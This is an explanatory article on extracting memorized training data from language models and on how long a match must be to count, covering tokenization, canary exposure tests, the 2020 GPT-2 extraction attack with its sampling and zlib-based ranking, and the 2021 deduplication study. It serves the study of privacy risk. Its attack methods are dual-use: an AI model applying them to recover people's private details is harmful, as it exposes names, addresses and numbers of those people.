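# Extracting training data from language models, and how long a match must be to count

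## What extraction is, and why a match needs a minimum length

Training data extraction means recovering passages from a language model's training text by prompting the model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on these models. Much of a model's output is newly worded, but some of it repeats the training text word for word. This matters for privacy because text gathered from the web contains names, addresses and phone numbers, and for copyright because it also contains books and news articles.

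To count repeated passages, researchers must decide how long a match between a model's output and an existing text must be before it no longer looks like coincidence. Most studies of extraction attacks require 50 tokens, a length that dates to 2021 work on removing duplicates from training data. Others measure the match in characters or words.

### How a model produces text

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Developers usually build the vocabulary by taking a sample of text and repeatedly merging the pairs of units that occur together most often, until the list reaches the size they want (Roberts, Han and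 Albanie, 2026, *How Long Is a Piece of String?*). As a result, common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several.

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so a prompt has one fixed continuation. Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. A common variant, top-k sampling, limits each draw to the k most probable tokens, such as the top 40.

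The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 90%. Sampling produces the whole passage about 0.5% of the time. At the same 90% per token, the figure is 35% for ten tokens and about 0.003% for a hundred. If each token has a probability of 99.9%, sampling produces all 50 in about 95% of attempts. So a long exact match under sampling suggests that the model gave every token a probability close to 100%, which is hard to explain for ordinary prose unless the model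 has stored the passage. Greedy decoding hides these differences because it reproduces the passage every time if each token is the most probable one, whether its probability is 90% or 99.9%.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorized a training passage when it has encoded that specific passage and gives it unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized passage by prompting it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and points out that a model can memorize a passage without reliably reproducing it under any prompt. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model had not memorized the passage.

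An exact copy in an output is not always extraction. If a user pastes in a paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, a capable model will do so whether or not the paragraph was in its training data. The text came from the prompt, so the copy is not evidence that the model memorized it.

Regurgitation is the output of text that exactly reproduces training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) trace the word to Nasr and colleagues, who used it in 2023 for text obtained by an attack. Aerni and colleagues use a separate term, non-adversarial reproduction, for copying that occurs when a user asks for something like a cover letter or a tutorial without trying to extract training data.

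The people who run such tests also differ in what they can access. An attacker does not have the training data, and often can only send the model text and read its output, without seeing its inner workings. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. The attacker must guess which prompts will work, then find out whether the output came from the training data. When a company keeps that data secret, researchers instead search a reference corpus, which is a large body of text that probably overlaps with it. A passage missing from the reference corpus may still have been in the training data, so the number of matches tends to understate the copying.

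An auditor who has the training data can prompt the model with passages from it and check whether it continues them correctly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some prefix p of length k followed directly by s, and the model, prompted with p, produces s under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the prompt "My phone number is" yields "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

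The vocabulary has changed since then. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) uses "extractable" only for what an attacker without the training data can obtain, and "discoverable" for what an auditor finds. An auditor can give the model the exact opening of a training document, which an attacker usually cannot do. Most recent papers follow this usage, but percentages from two papers may not be comparable if the papers use "extractable" in different senses.

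### Two ways of being wrong

Without a minimum length, any of these tests would find copying everywhere, because single words and stock phrases match. Aerni and colleagues give the example of "to the best of my understanding", a 31-character idiom that a fluent model has to know. They searched a ten-terabyte collection of web text and found that almost every model output, and almost every text by a human writer, shared a run of at least 30 characters with it. Only about 2.5% of the model outputs contained a shared run of 100 characters. These results depend partly on the size of the collection, since searching more text turns up more short matches by accident.

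A false positive is a match that a researcher counts as memorized although the model could have produced it without having seen the passage. Raising the minimum length removes most false positives, but not all, because some long strings are easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2, an older model, the openings of passages from a dataset it had not been trained on, and it still completed some of them correctly for 50 tokens. The correct completions were mostly number sequences, repetitions of the same few tokens and common phrases. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) therefore combines length with other filters. It requires at least 50 tokens to exclude short chance matches, then checks separately for code and boilerplate, and for text that occurs many times in the training data.

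The opposite error is a false negative, where the test misses a memorized passage. A high threshold misses short secrets almost by definition. Satvaty and colleagues imagine a training set with the sentence "John Smith's phone number is 012345678." The sentence has 39 characters, so even a perfect copy would fail a 50-character threshold. It would also fail a 50-token threshold, since 39 characters of plain English cannot make 50 tokens. In their example, the model instead writes "I called John Smith yesterday and entered this number into my phone: 012345678", which reveals the number but shares no run of more than about ten characters with the original.

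No single length avoids both errors. Cooper and colleagues observed in 2026 that researchers generally accept more false negatives in return for fewer false positives, because they consider a mistaken claim of memorization the worse error. That seems right when the dispute is over whether a model copied somebody's book, but it fits a privacy audit much less well, because the nine digits may be the only part anyone cares about.

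### Tokens, words and characters

A threshold also needs a unit, which can be characters (letters, digits, spaces and punctuation marks), words or tokens. Tokens are the natural unit for people who work with models, but they vary a good deal in length in ordinary text.

Roberts and colleagues use the example sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." It has 12 words and 60 characters, counting spaces. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into 15 tokens, the newer GPT-4o's into 16, and the early Llama models' into 18. There are more tokens than words partly because punctuation marks usually take tokens of their own. A 50-token match would need about three sentences of this length, while this one sentence would be enough to meet a 50-character threshold.

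The ratio differs for other kinds of text. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), which announced that model, gives token counts for one greeting in 20 languages under the company's old and new tokenizers. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the vocabulary had grown from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. For code, *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Roziere, 2024) runs a few lines of Python through the tokenizers of GPT-2 and GPT-4. The table compares these examples, and its last column scales each one up to 50 tokens.

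| Text | Characters | Tokens, smaller → larger vocabulary | Characters in 50 tokens, smaller → larger vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog sentence, English (GPT-4 → GPT-4o) | 60 | 15 → 16 | 200 → 190 |
| Greeting, English (GPT-4 → GPT-4o) | 82 | 27 → 24 | 150 → 170 |
| Greeting, Chinese (GPT-4 → GPT-4o) | 34 | 34 → 24 | 50 → 70 |
| Greeting, Hindi (GPT-4 → GPT-4o) | 87 | 90 → 31 | 50 → 140 |
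| Python snippet (GPT-2 → GPT-4) | about 117 | 52 → 40 | 110 → 145 |

The difference is most striking in the Hindi row, where the older tokenizer used about one token per character of the greeting. At that rate, a 50-token rule required only about 50 characters of Hindi. With the newer tokenizer, it requires nearly three times as many. A larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, but the hedgehog sentence is an exception.

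The number of tokens code takes is less settled than the table suggests. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, reports that code takes more than twice as many tokens per word as the corpus's other sources, largely because of line breaks and tabs. But Roberts and colleagues tested ten newer tokenizers and found that Python code took among the fewest tokens per character of any kind of text, about as few as essays. The count depends heavily on how well a tokenizer handles blank space.

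### What 50 tokens come to

Two published conversions of the 50-token rule into characters disagree. Carlini and colleagues report that 50 tokens average 127 characters, or 25 words, in the training set of GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models. Aerni and colleagues put 50 tokens at 150 to 200 characters. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English, four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, gives 200 characters and 37 or 38 words.

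Both conversions can be right, because they may describe different text. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte mixture that includes books and web pages but also a lot of source code and technical writing. It uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which uses many tokens to encode code and technical text. A range of 150 to 200 characters works out to three or four characters per token, about the same as in ordinary English prose.

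By a rough estimate, the tokenizer accounts for only part of the gap. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes a later model with a newer tokenizer, reports that this tokenizer needed about 10% fewer tokens than GPT-2's on the Pile. The clear savings were in the parts with a lot of code, and there was hardly any difference on ordinary English web text. A 10% saving would raise the average from 127 characters to about 141, still short of 150. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the kind of text. Because 127 is an average, a 50-token match may be much shorter in a table of figures and much longer in a novel.

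### Where the tokenizer cuts

The tokenizer affects the length of a match and can also affect whether a search finds one. A character match compares the text itself, while a token match compares two lists of token numbers. The same characters can have different token numbers depending on the surrounding text, so a token search can miss a match that a character search would find.

*Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example of a string whose tokens change with the text around it. On its own, "-." is a single token, number 14863. It occurs twice in "a-.-.b", but there the tokenizer groups the characters differently, so a search for token 14863 finds nothing. The same happens on a smaller scale in prose. In OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, the word "Red" has one token number at the start of a sentence and another in the middle, where the token includes the space before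 it.

Differences between models' tokenizers add a further complication. Sanders (2022), in *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, shows that GPT-3's tokenizer keeps "establishment" whole inside "antidisestablishmentarianism", while GPT-4's splits it into "establish" and "ment". *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) explains that many token sequences can spell the same text, and that even a single model sometimes generates one that its own tokenizer would not produce. Its output may then contain the same characters as a training passage but different tokens.

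In ordinary English, differences in token boundaries probably have little effect on a match. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows, so the boundaries tend to line up again at the next word, and a long match loses a token or so at its edges. This loss matters mainly for passages close to the threshold, where 50 tokens can become 49. Token boundaries also matter when a researcher chooses where a test passage begins. In their work on books, Cooper and colleagues did not know how developers had divided the books into token sequences for training, so they started a new test every ten characters.

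Researchers can avoid the problem by turning the tokens back into text and comparing characters, as Aerni and colleagues did with their threshold of 50. But the same message can take more characters in one language than in another. OpenAI's greeting takes 82 characters in English and 34 in Chinese, so a model that had memorized both versions could reach the threshold only in English.

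## The 2020 attack on GPT-2, which had no fixed length

Researchers do not need a minimum length if they already know which passage they are looking for. They can plant a made-up secret in the training data, train a model on it, and measure how much more likely the model is to produce that secret than others of the same form. Carlini, Liu and colleagues developed this test in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), and three of them later joined the team that attacked GPT-2 in 2020. That attack had no planted secrets and no minimum length. People read the model's output and decided what counted as a copy.

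### Planted secrets and exposure

The researchers call a planted secret a canary. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to about five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then computed the probability that the model gave to the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number ranked first. The second, 281265117, differs from it by one digit and was about 15 times less likely.

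Exposure turns a canary's place in this list into a score:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Among a billion candidates, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30, one ranked thousandth has about 20, and one ranked halfway down the list has 1. Each further point halves the share of candidates that are at least as likely as the canary under the model. If training had no effect on the canary's rank, the canary would have about a one in a thousand chance of reaching an exposure of 10.

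Exposure doesn't need a minimum length, which is only an indirect way to rule out coincidence. It measures the chance of coincidence directly, because all the candidates have the same form and the researchers picked the planted one at random. Nine digits are therefore enough. The probability that the model gives the canary would not be enough on its own, because it depends on how natural the text is. The researchers point out that any decent model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

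A canary can have high exposure without ever appearing in the model's output. In the random-number experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary started with 2, so greedy decoding from that prompt would have missed it. To recover canaries, the researchers wrote a search program that tracks many partial numbers and always extends the most probable one. With about a billion candidates, the search always succeeded when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Scores can exceed 30 because the researchers estimated them from a fitted curve. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same exposure formula but measures recovery separately, because high exposure doesn't guarantee that the model will output the canary.

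The search also worked on secrets that nobody had planted. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent social security or credit card numbers. Of the ten numbers they list, the search recovered two credit card numbers and one social security number. The credit card numbers have 16 digits and the social security number has nine, so a rule requiring a match of 50 characters would have missed all three.

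To measure exposure, a tester must already know the secret and its format. Someone attacking a finished model usually knows neither. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, describe the canary test as the simpler problem for this reason. Their own attack had to find whatever the model had memorized.

### From 600,000 samples to 1,800 candidates

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI released the model but not the text, so the researchers could not consult the training data while they designed the attack.

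The researchers began by generating three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long, or roughly 200 words. For the first set, they gave the model only a start-of-text marker and drew each token from the 40 most probable. This tended to produce the same texts repeatedly, including several hundred copies of a streaming site's user guidelines. For the second set, they made the probabilities more even for only the first 20 tokens, so that the samples started in more varied ways. For the third set, they started each sample with five to ten tokens of text from the web.

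The three sets came to some 120 million words, far too many to read. The researchers therefore ranked the samples by how likely they were to contain memorized text. Their basic measure was perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. At 90% per token it is about 1.1, and the minimum is 1. Memorized text should have low perplexity, but any other text that is easy to predict has low perplexity too. When the researchers ranked samples by perplexity alone, most of the false positives near the top were repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over.

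To keep repetitive text from ranking highly, the researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One such measure came from zlib, a common file-compression program that shortens text mainly by exploiting repetition. They divided the logarithm of the perplexity by the number of bits in the compressed text. A phrase repeated fifty times compresses to very few bits, so the ratio is high and the sample moves down the ranking. A list of unusual headlines hardly compresses, so if GPT-2 still predicts it well, the ratio is low and the sample moves to the top.

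Three more rankings used the same idea. Two compared GPT-2 with its Small and Medium versions, which have less capacity to memorize rare text. Another compared the perplexity of a sample with that of its lowercase version, because memorized text often depends on exact capitalization. The last ranking used the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch in the sample, to catch a memorized passage surrounded by new text.

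Combining the three sets of samples with the six rankings gave 18 configurations. For each one, the researchers took the top 1,000 samples, removed near-duplicates and picked 100 to inspect. They favoured higher ranks, so about half of the 100 came from the top 250. The table shows how many of the 100 were memorized in each configuration.

| Ranking | Start marker only | More varied openings | Openings from the web |
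|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Different examples in total | 191 | 140 | 273 |

The best configuration combined openings from the web with the zlib ratio, and 67% of its candidates were memorized. The researchers found 604 different memorized examples among the 1,800 candidates, or about a third. The counts for the 18 configurations add up to more than 604 because some examples appeared in several rankings.

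News was the largest category, with 109 examples, followed by 79 log files and error reports. Other examples included software licences, lists of games and countries, working web addresses, source code and passages of scripture. According to Wallace and colleagues, about 13% of the examples contained names or contact details of people or companies. One gave a person's full name with their correct postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

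The 604 examples came from 0.1% of the 600,000 samples. The researchers call this figure an extremely loose lower bound on how often GPT-2 copies its training data, because they inspected only 1,800 samples.

### A definition based on rarity

Some of this text is harmless to repeat. GPT-2 can reproduce the entire MIT licence, a standard software licence, but the licence occurs thousands of times on the web. To separate such cases from the worrying ones, Carlini and colleagues defined k-eidetic memorization, after a word for photographic memory. They call a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation of that length. An extractable string is k-eidetic memorized if it occurs in at most k training documents. The licence meets this definition only for a very large k. Cases with a lower k are more serious, such as an extractable phone number that occurs on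 a single web page, which is 1-eidetic memorized.

The definition sets no minimum length, although the researchers write that, for any given k, memorizing a longer string is intuitively more harmful than memorizing a shorter one. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, repeats the definition without adding a minimum length.

Rarity cannot replace length as a guard against coincidence, because a string can be rare in the training data and still be easy to predict. About ten of the 604 examples were lists of dates or numbers. The researchers describe number sequences that include integers counting up from some value and the Fibonacci numbers. The 2022 study by Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-2 can continue number sequences even when they come from text it was not trained on. A few of the 604 may therefore be false positives, even though they occur in the training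 data.

A low k can also make a string look rarer than it is, because k counts documents and ignores repetition within them. The researchers found one page in the training data that listed many links to Reddit, some dozens or hundreds of times. They gave GPT-2 the part that all the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations. Of the 13 links they report on, all with a k of 1, the model produced the ten that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. As with the canaries, the researchers did not need a minimum length because they knew the exact links they were looking for.

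### What counted as a match

One of four authors read each of the 1,800 candidates and searched for parts of it on Google, because the researchers had no list of targets to check against. The author marked a candidate as memorized if "a non-trivial substring" matched a web page exactly, but the paper does not define "non-trivial".

A match on the web does not prove that the text was in GPT-2's training data. The researchers therefore sent the samples they had marked, along with the matching substrings, to the GPT-2 team at OpenAI. That team searched the training data for 3-grams, which are sequences of three words. For example, "my phone number is listed" contains the 3-grams "my phone number", "phone number is" and "number is listed". A sample passed if all the 3-grams of its matching substring occurred close together in the training data. OpenAI used this looser test because the same text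 can be split into tokens in different ways. By this description, the 3-grams did not have to be in their original order, so only the Google search required an exact match.

Neither check set a minimum length, so the researchers could accept strings that any of the later thresholds would exclude. They list nine random-looking strings, 10 to 87 characters long, that GPT-2 reproduced and that each occur in only one training document. Six are shorter than 50 characters, so they would also fail a 50-token rule.

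Another example is a UUID, an identifier that software generates so that no two are likely to be the same. It has 36 characters and occurs in one training document. There are more than 10³⁶ possible UUIDs, so GPT-2 could not plausibly have produced a real one by chance. The match is therefore stronger evidence of memorization than many much longer ones.

The length of a match also depends on the prompt, so an example counted as a short match could be part of a much longer memorized passage. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of pi under greedy decoding. Given "pi is 3.14159", it got 799 digits right. The researchers also extended one snippet of source code into an entire 1,450-line file by prompting the model with what it had already produced.

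### A threshold the paper did not use

In the paper's method, 50 tokens is only the width of the window in the sixth ranking. The researchers chose this width after briefly trying other values. The window helped select samples for a person to read but played no part in deciding whether a sample contained a match. A sample could rank highly because of a 50-token stretch and then count as memorized because of a much shorter string, or turn out to contain no match.

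Even so, later papers cite the GPT-2 attack as a source of the 50-token rule. Aerni and colleagues say their threshold of 50 characters is shorter than the 50 tokens "used in previous studies on adversarial extraction". They cite the GPT-2 attack and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), but only the second required 50 tokens. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both the GPT-2 paper and the Aerni paper that misdescribes it. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) credits lengths of 32 and 50 tokens to two earlier papers, one of them a 2021 paper by Carlini and colleagues, presumably the GPT-2 attack, which appeared at a conference that year.

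It is easy to cite the 2020 attack for a 50-token minimum by mistake, since several of the same researchers adopted that minimum soon afterwards. A reader who trusts the citation would think the 604 examples were all at least 50 tokens long, and might compare them directly with later counts that did use that minimum.

### The limits of checking by hand

A person can judge a string by its content as well as its length, and can see that ten random characters are better evidence than a thirty-character stock phrase. But checking by hand is slow, and Carlini (2020) wrote in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* that the need for manual verification had limited the total. Nasr and colleagues estimated that the attack recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Their automated search later found 165,628 different 50-token strings in new output from the same model.

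Nobody could repeat the original count exactly, either. Only one author judged each sample, so there is no way to tell how often two would have disagreed about what was "non-trivial". The results also depended on what Google could find at the time. Some of the memorized text had already disappeared from its original pages and survived only in Google's stored copies. The researchers left out several working web addresses because they could not find where GPT-2 had got them. OpenAI's search could remove false positives but could not find anything the researchers had missed, because OpenAI received only the samples they had already marked as memorized.

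A fixed length solves the practical problem because a program can apply it to any amount of text and get the same answer each time. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes 50 tokens as "widely accepted as long enough" to support a claim of extraction. That is a sensible minimum for ordinary prose, but it would exclude the 36-character identifier in GPT-2's output.

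## The 2021 deduplication study that set the threshold at 50 tokens

The 50-token minimum comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), a study of repetition in training data. Web text is often repeated, because news sites carry the same articles and shops generate many product pages from one template. The team wanted to remove this repetition, so they had to decide how long a shared run of text must be to count as a repeat. They chose 50 tokens, then used the same length to measure how much training text their models copied. Two of the researchers, Katherine Lee and Nicholas Carlini, had also worked on the GPT-2 attack.

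### Finding repeats with a suffix array

The researchers examined four English datasets: C4, with 360 million web documents; RealNews, a collection of news articles; the English part of a Wikipedia dataset; and LM1B, with 30 million single sentences of news commentary. The creators of C4 and RealNews had already removed some duplicates, but many remained. One 61-word passage of garbled advice about wedding design occurred 61,036 times in C4. RealNews's creators had compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so they could miss a copy with a different opening.

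Checking every C4 document against every other would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. Lee and colleagues avoid this with a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from a given position to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order.

| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starts at letter | Opening shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
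| a | 6 | – |
| ana | 4 | a |
| anana | 2 | ana |
| banana | 1 | none |
| na | 5 | none |
| nana | 3 | na |

The middle column is the suffix array, 6 4 2 1 5 3. Alphabetical order puts suffixes that start with the same letters next to each other, so a program can find every repeat by comparing each suffix with the one above it. With a minimum of three letters, the only repeat it finds in "banana" is "ana", which starts at letters 2 and 4.

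The researchers joined all the documents in a dataset into one long sequence, sorted its suffixes into a suffix array, and looked for neighbouring suffixes that shared at least their first 50 tokens. A machine with 96 processor cores built the suffix array for C4 in under 12 hours. Removing the duplicates then took less than an hour.

### From 10 tokens to 25 to 50

To choose the minimum, the researchers measured how often strings of each length recur. Let S(i, k) be the k tokens that start at position i in the dataset. For a position i picked at random, they computed:

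m(k) = Pr[ S(i, k) = S(j, k) for some other position j ]

In "banana", five of the six positions start a one-letter string that also occurs elsewhere, so m(1) is 5/6. Similarly, m(2) is 4/6, m(3) is 2/6, and m(4) is 0. m(k) never rises as k grows, because any repeated string of k + 1 tokens starts with a repeated string of k tokens.

Lee and colleagues plotted m(k) for the four datasets and found a bend in the curve at 10 tokens. Shorter matches were common, as expected from stock phrases and ordinary grammar. Most matches beyond the bend probably belong to much longer copied passages. A copied article of 500 tokens produces matches at every length up to 500, so raising the minimum from 20 to 30 tokens has little effect on the matches it produces.

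The researchers inspected 25-token matches by hand and found no false positives. They then doubled the length to 50 tokens to have "an exceptionally large margin for error".

So the direct evidence is for matches of 25 tokens, and doubling the length to 50 adds a safety margin. The evidence is hard to weigh because Lee and colleagues do not report how many matches they inspected. If they read 100 and found no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.3% if they read 1,000. They also do not define a false positive, but here it presumably means two documents that share wording by chance.

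The 50-token minimum misses some real duplicates. In LM1B, 90% of the entries are shorter than 50 tokens, so the method could not match them even if they were identical. It flagged only 0.76% of LM1B's tokens, compared with 7.18% in C4 and 19.4% in RealNews. A second method, which compares whole documents and tolerates small differences, marked 4.86% of LM1B's entries as near-duplicates. In one such pair, two sentences about trips back to Cleveland differed by little more than a comma.

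Setting the minimum match length too short damages ordinary text. *Suffix Array Substring*, the manual for a text-dedup tool built on the researchers' code, quotes their example, in which deleting every repeat of 10 characters might turn "Alice wanted to go to the store" into "Alice wantedstore". Even with longer minimums, deletion can leave odd fragments between the deleted passages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on training a more recent model, describes a "fuzzy" version of the method that deals with them.

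### What a match between documents shows

Lee and colleagues reason that people rarely express an idea in exactly the same words unless one has copied the other or both are quoting a common source. Their inspection of 25-token matches supports this, and 50-token matches should be even more reliable evidence of shared text. When two web pages share 50 tokens in a row, copying is by far the most likely explanation.

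A model may produce a 50-token run from its training data without having memorized it. The researchers inspected matches between documents, and most of those documents were written by people or generated from simple templates. A language model favours predictable continuations, so it is more likely than a person to arrive at an existing string by prediction alone. GPT-2 did this with number sequences from text outside its training data.

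Coincidental matches also matter less in deduplication than in measuring memorization. If two pages happen to contain the same list of numbers, deleting one copy removes almost no information from the dataset. But if a model outputs that list by coincidence, counting it as memorized overstates how much the model memorized.

The curve for m(k) also describes only these four datasets, and accidental matches are more likely in a larger collection. The 2023 study that searched nine terabytes of text for ChatGPT's output justified the 50-token threshold separately.

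### Copies in text generated without a prompt

Lee and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-2. They trained one on the original C4, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without repeated runs of 50 tokens. Each model then generated 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens with no prompt, drawing each token from the 50 most probable.

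Lee et al. counted a generated token as memorized if it was part of a run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. In a 200-token sample with one copied run of 60 tokens, 30% of the tokens would count. If the sample had four separate copied runs of 49 tokens each, no tokens would count, even though 196 of the 200 were copied.

The table gives the share of generated tokens that counted as memorized, after the model had gone through its training data once and twice.

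| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 without repeated 50-token runs | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The researchers summarize this as a tenfold reduction. The individual ratios range from about 6 to 14, depending on the method and the number of passes. They trained only one large model on each dataset, so some of that variation may be noise.

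The last row is partly circular, because the researchers removed repeated runs of at least 50 tokens and then counted copies of at least 50 tokens. Repeats of 49 tokens stayed in the dataset, and the test would miss a case where the model copied only those tokens. But the share also fell sharply in the middle row, where the researchers had found duplicates by comparing whole documents, so using the same length twice is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

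The deduplicated models also help estimate roughly how many matches were coincidences. They predicted ordinary English about as well as the original model, so they should have produced predictable strings by chance about as often. Since at most 0.264% of their tokens counted as part of a match, coincidence probably explains only a small part of the original model's 1.926%. The researchers do not specify whether they searched the same version of C4 for every model. If they searched different versions, this argument is weaker, because deduplication removes stock text from the dataset, and with it some of the strings that a model could match by chance.

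The original model copied much more often when prompted. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had near-duplicates, it reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The researchers counted a continuation as reproduced if its edit similarity to the true text was above 0.8, rather than requiring an exact match of 50 tokens. An edit similarity above 0.8 means that turning one text into the other takes fewer edits than a fifth of the longer text's length.

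The researchers also applied the 50-token rule to models that other groups had released. In 25,000 published outputs of GROVER-Mega, a model trained to write news articles, 1.38% of the tokens were part of matches with RealNews. In about 200,000 outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, more than 5% of the tokens were part of matches with the Pile.

GPT-Neo's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that it was more prone to memorize. Fifty tokens may cover less text in the Pile than in news articles, because the Pile includes code and technical writing. Code also contains licences and other boilerplate that many files share. Lee and colleagues did not separate such harmless matches from phone numbers or other sensitive text, and they observed that much of what they found was fairly innocuous.

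These percentages can't be compared directly with the 604 memorized examples from GPT-2, because the two studies counted different things. The GPT-2 count covered only hand-checked samples and included each distinct example once. Lee and colleagues had the training data and could search all the output automatically. Their percentages count a passage every time the model produces it, so a few very common passages could account for much of the total.

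### How the number of copies affects regeneration

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) examined how strongly repetition in the training data affects what a model produces. They counted how often each string of a fixed length occurred in the training data and how often it appeared in a large amount of generated text. Three of their models were trained on OpenWebText, a 39-gigabyte web collection. The other two came from Lee and colleagues, who had trained one on the original C4 and the other on C4 without repeated 50-token runs.

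In these experiments, a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in the models' output about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a passage with one copy. If the models had drawn passages at random from the training data, it would have appeared only ten times as often. A thousand is ten cubed, so if the same relationship held at other counts, doubling the number of copies would make a passage about eight times as frequent in the output. The models still generated passages from the training data far less often than random draws would have, and very rarely generated passages that occurred only once.

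Unlike Lee and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues measured length in characters. Their default was 100 characters, or about 25 tokens of ordinary English, which is half the 50-token minimum. They presumably used this default for the thousandfold figure. For one model, they also tried other lengths. Longer strings matched less often, but the curve relating copies to regeneration kept nearly the same shape, so length seems to have little effect on how steeply copying rises with repetition.

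For the two C4 models, Kandpal and colleagues raised the minimum length to 400 characters. Lee and colleagues had removed repeats of 50 tokens or more, and Kandpal and colleagues wanted to be sure they counted nothing shorter. At four characters per token, 400 characters is about 100 tokens, roughly twice the 50-token threshold.

Kandpal and colleagues took a million samples from each model and found 1,427,212 different 400-character training strings from the model trained on the original data, and 68,090 from the one trained on deduplicated data. This 21-fold difference is larger than the ninefold or 14-fold difference Lee and colleagues found for the same two kinds of training data. The longer minimum match may be part of the reason, but Kandpal and colleagues also counted each string only once, however often the model produced it.

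Repetition also matters in the second half of an attack, when the attacker must pick out the copied text from everything else. Kandpal and colleagues tested three of the scores from the GPT-2 attack, based on zlib, a smaller model and lower case. They measured how often each score ranked a copied string above a newly worded one, where guessing would give 50%. The best result was about 90% for strings with many copies in the training data, but all three scores did little better than guessing for strings that occurred only once.

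These results help explain why an attack on a finished model tends to find repeated passages, such as the Reddit links in the GPT-2 attack. Counts of long matches will therefore tend to include a lot of widely repeated text, such as licences and advertisements, and provide little information about private details that occur only once.

### A threshold in bytes

The code that Lee and colleagues released measures length in bytes, and its documentation describes each match as 100 bytes long. It doesn't explain that number, but 100 bytes would equal 50 tokens if each token took up two bytes. Two bytes can represent 65,536 values, enough for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The documentation also notes that tokenizing shrinks a dataset by roughly half, which is consistent with about four bytes of English becoming one two-byte token.

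Tokenizing is optional, however, and without it the 100-byte minimum equals 100 characters of plain English, or about 25 tokens, because each character takes one byte. Chinese and Hindi characters usually take three bytes each, so the same minimum is only about 33 characters. The text-dedup tool works on plain text and has a default minimum of 100 bytes. Anyone who uses it with that default and cites the 2021 study for a 50-token threshold is applying about half that length in English.

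The table converts these minimums at four characters per token.

| Use | Stated minimum | Characters of English | Tokens of English |
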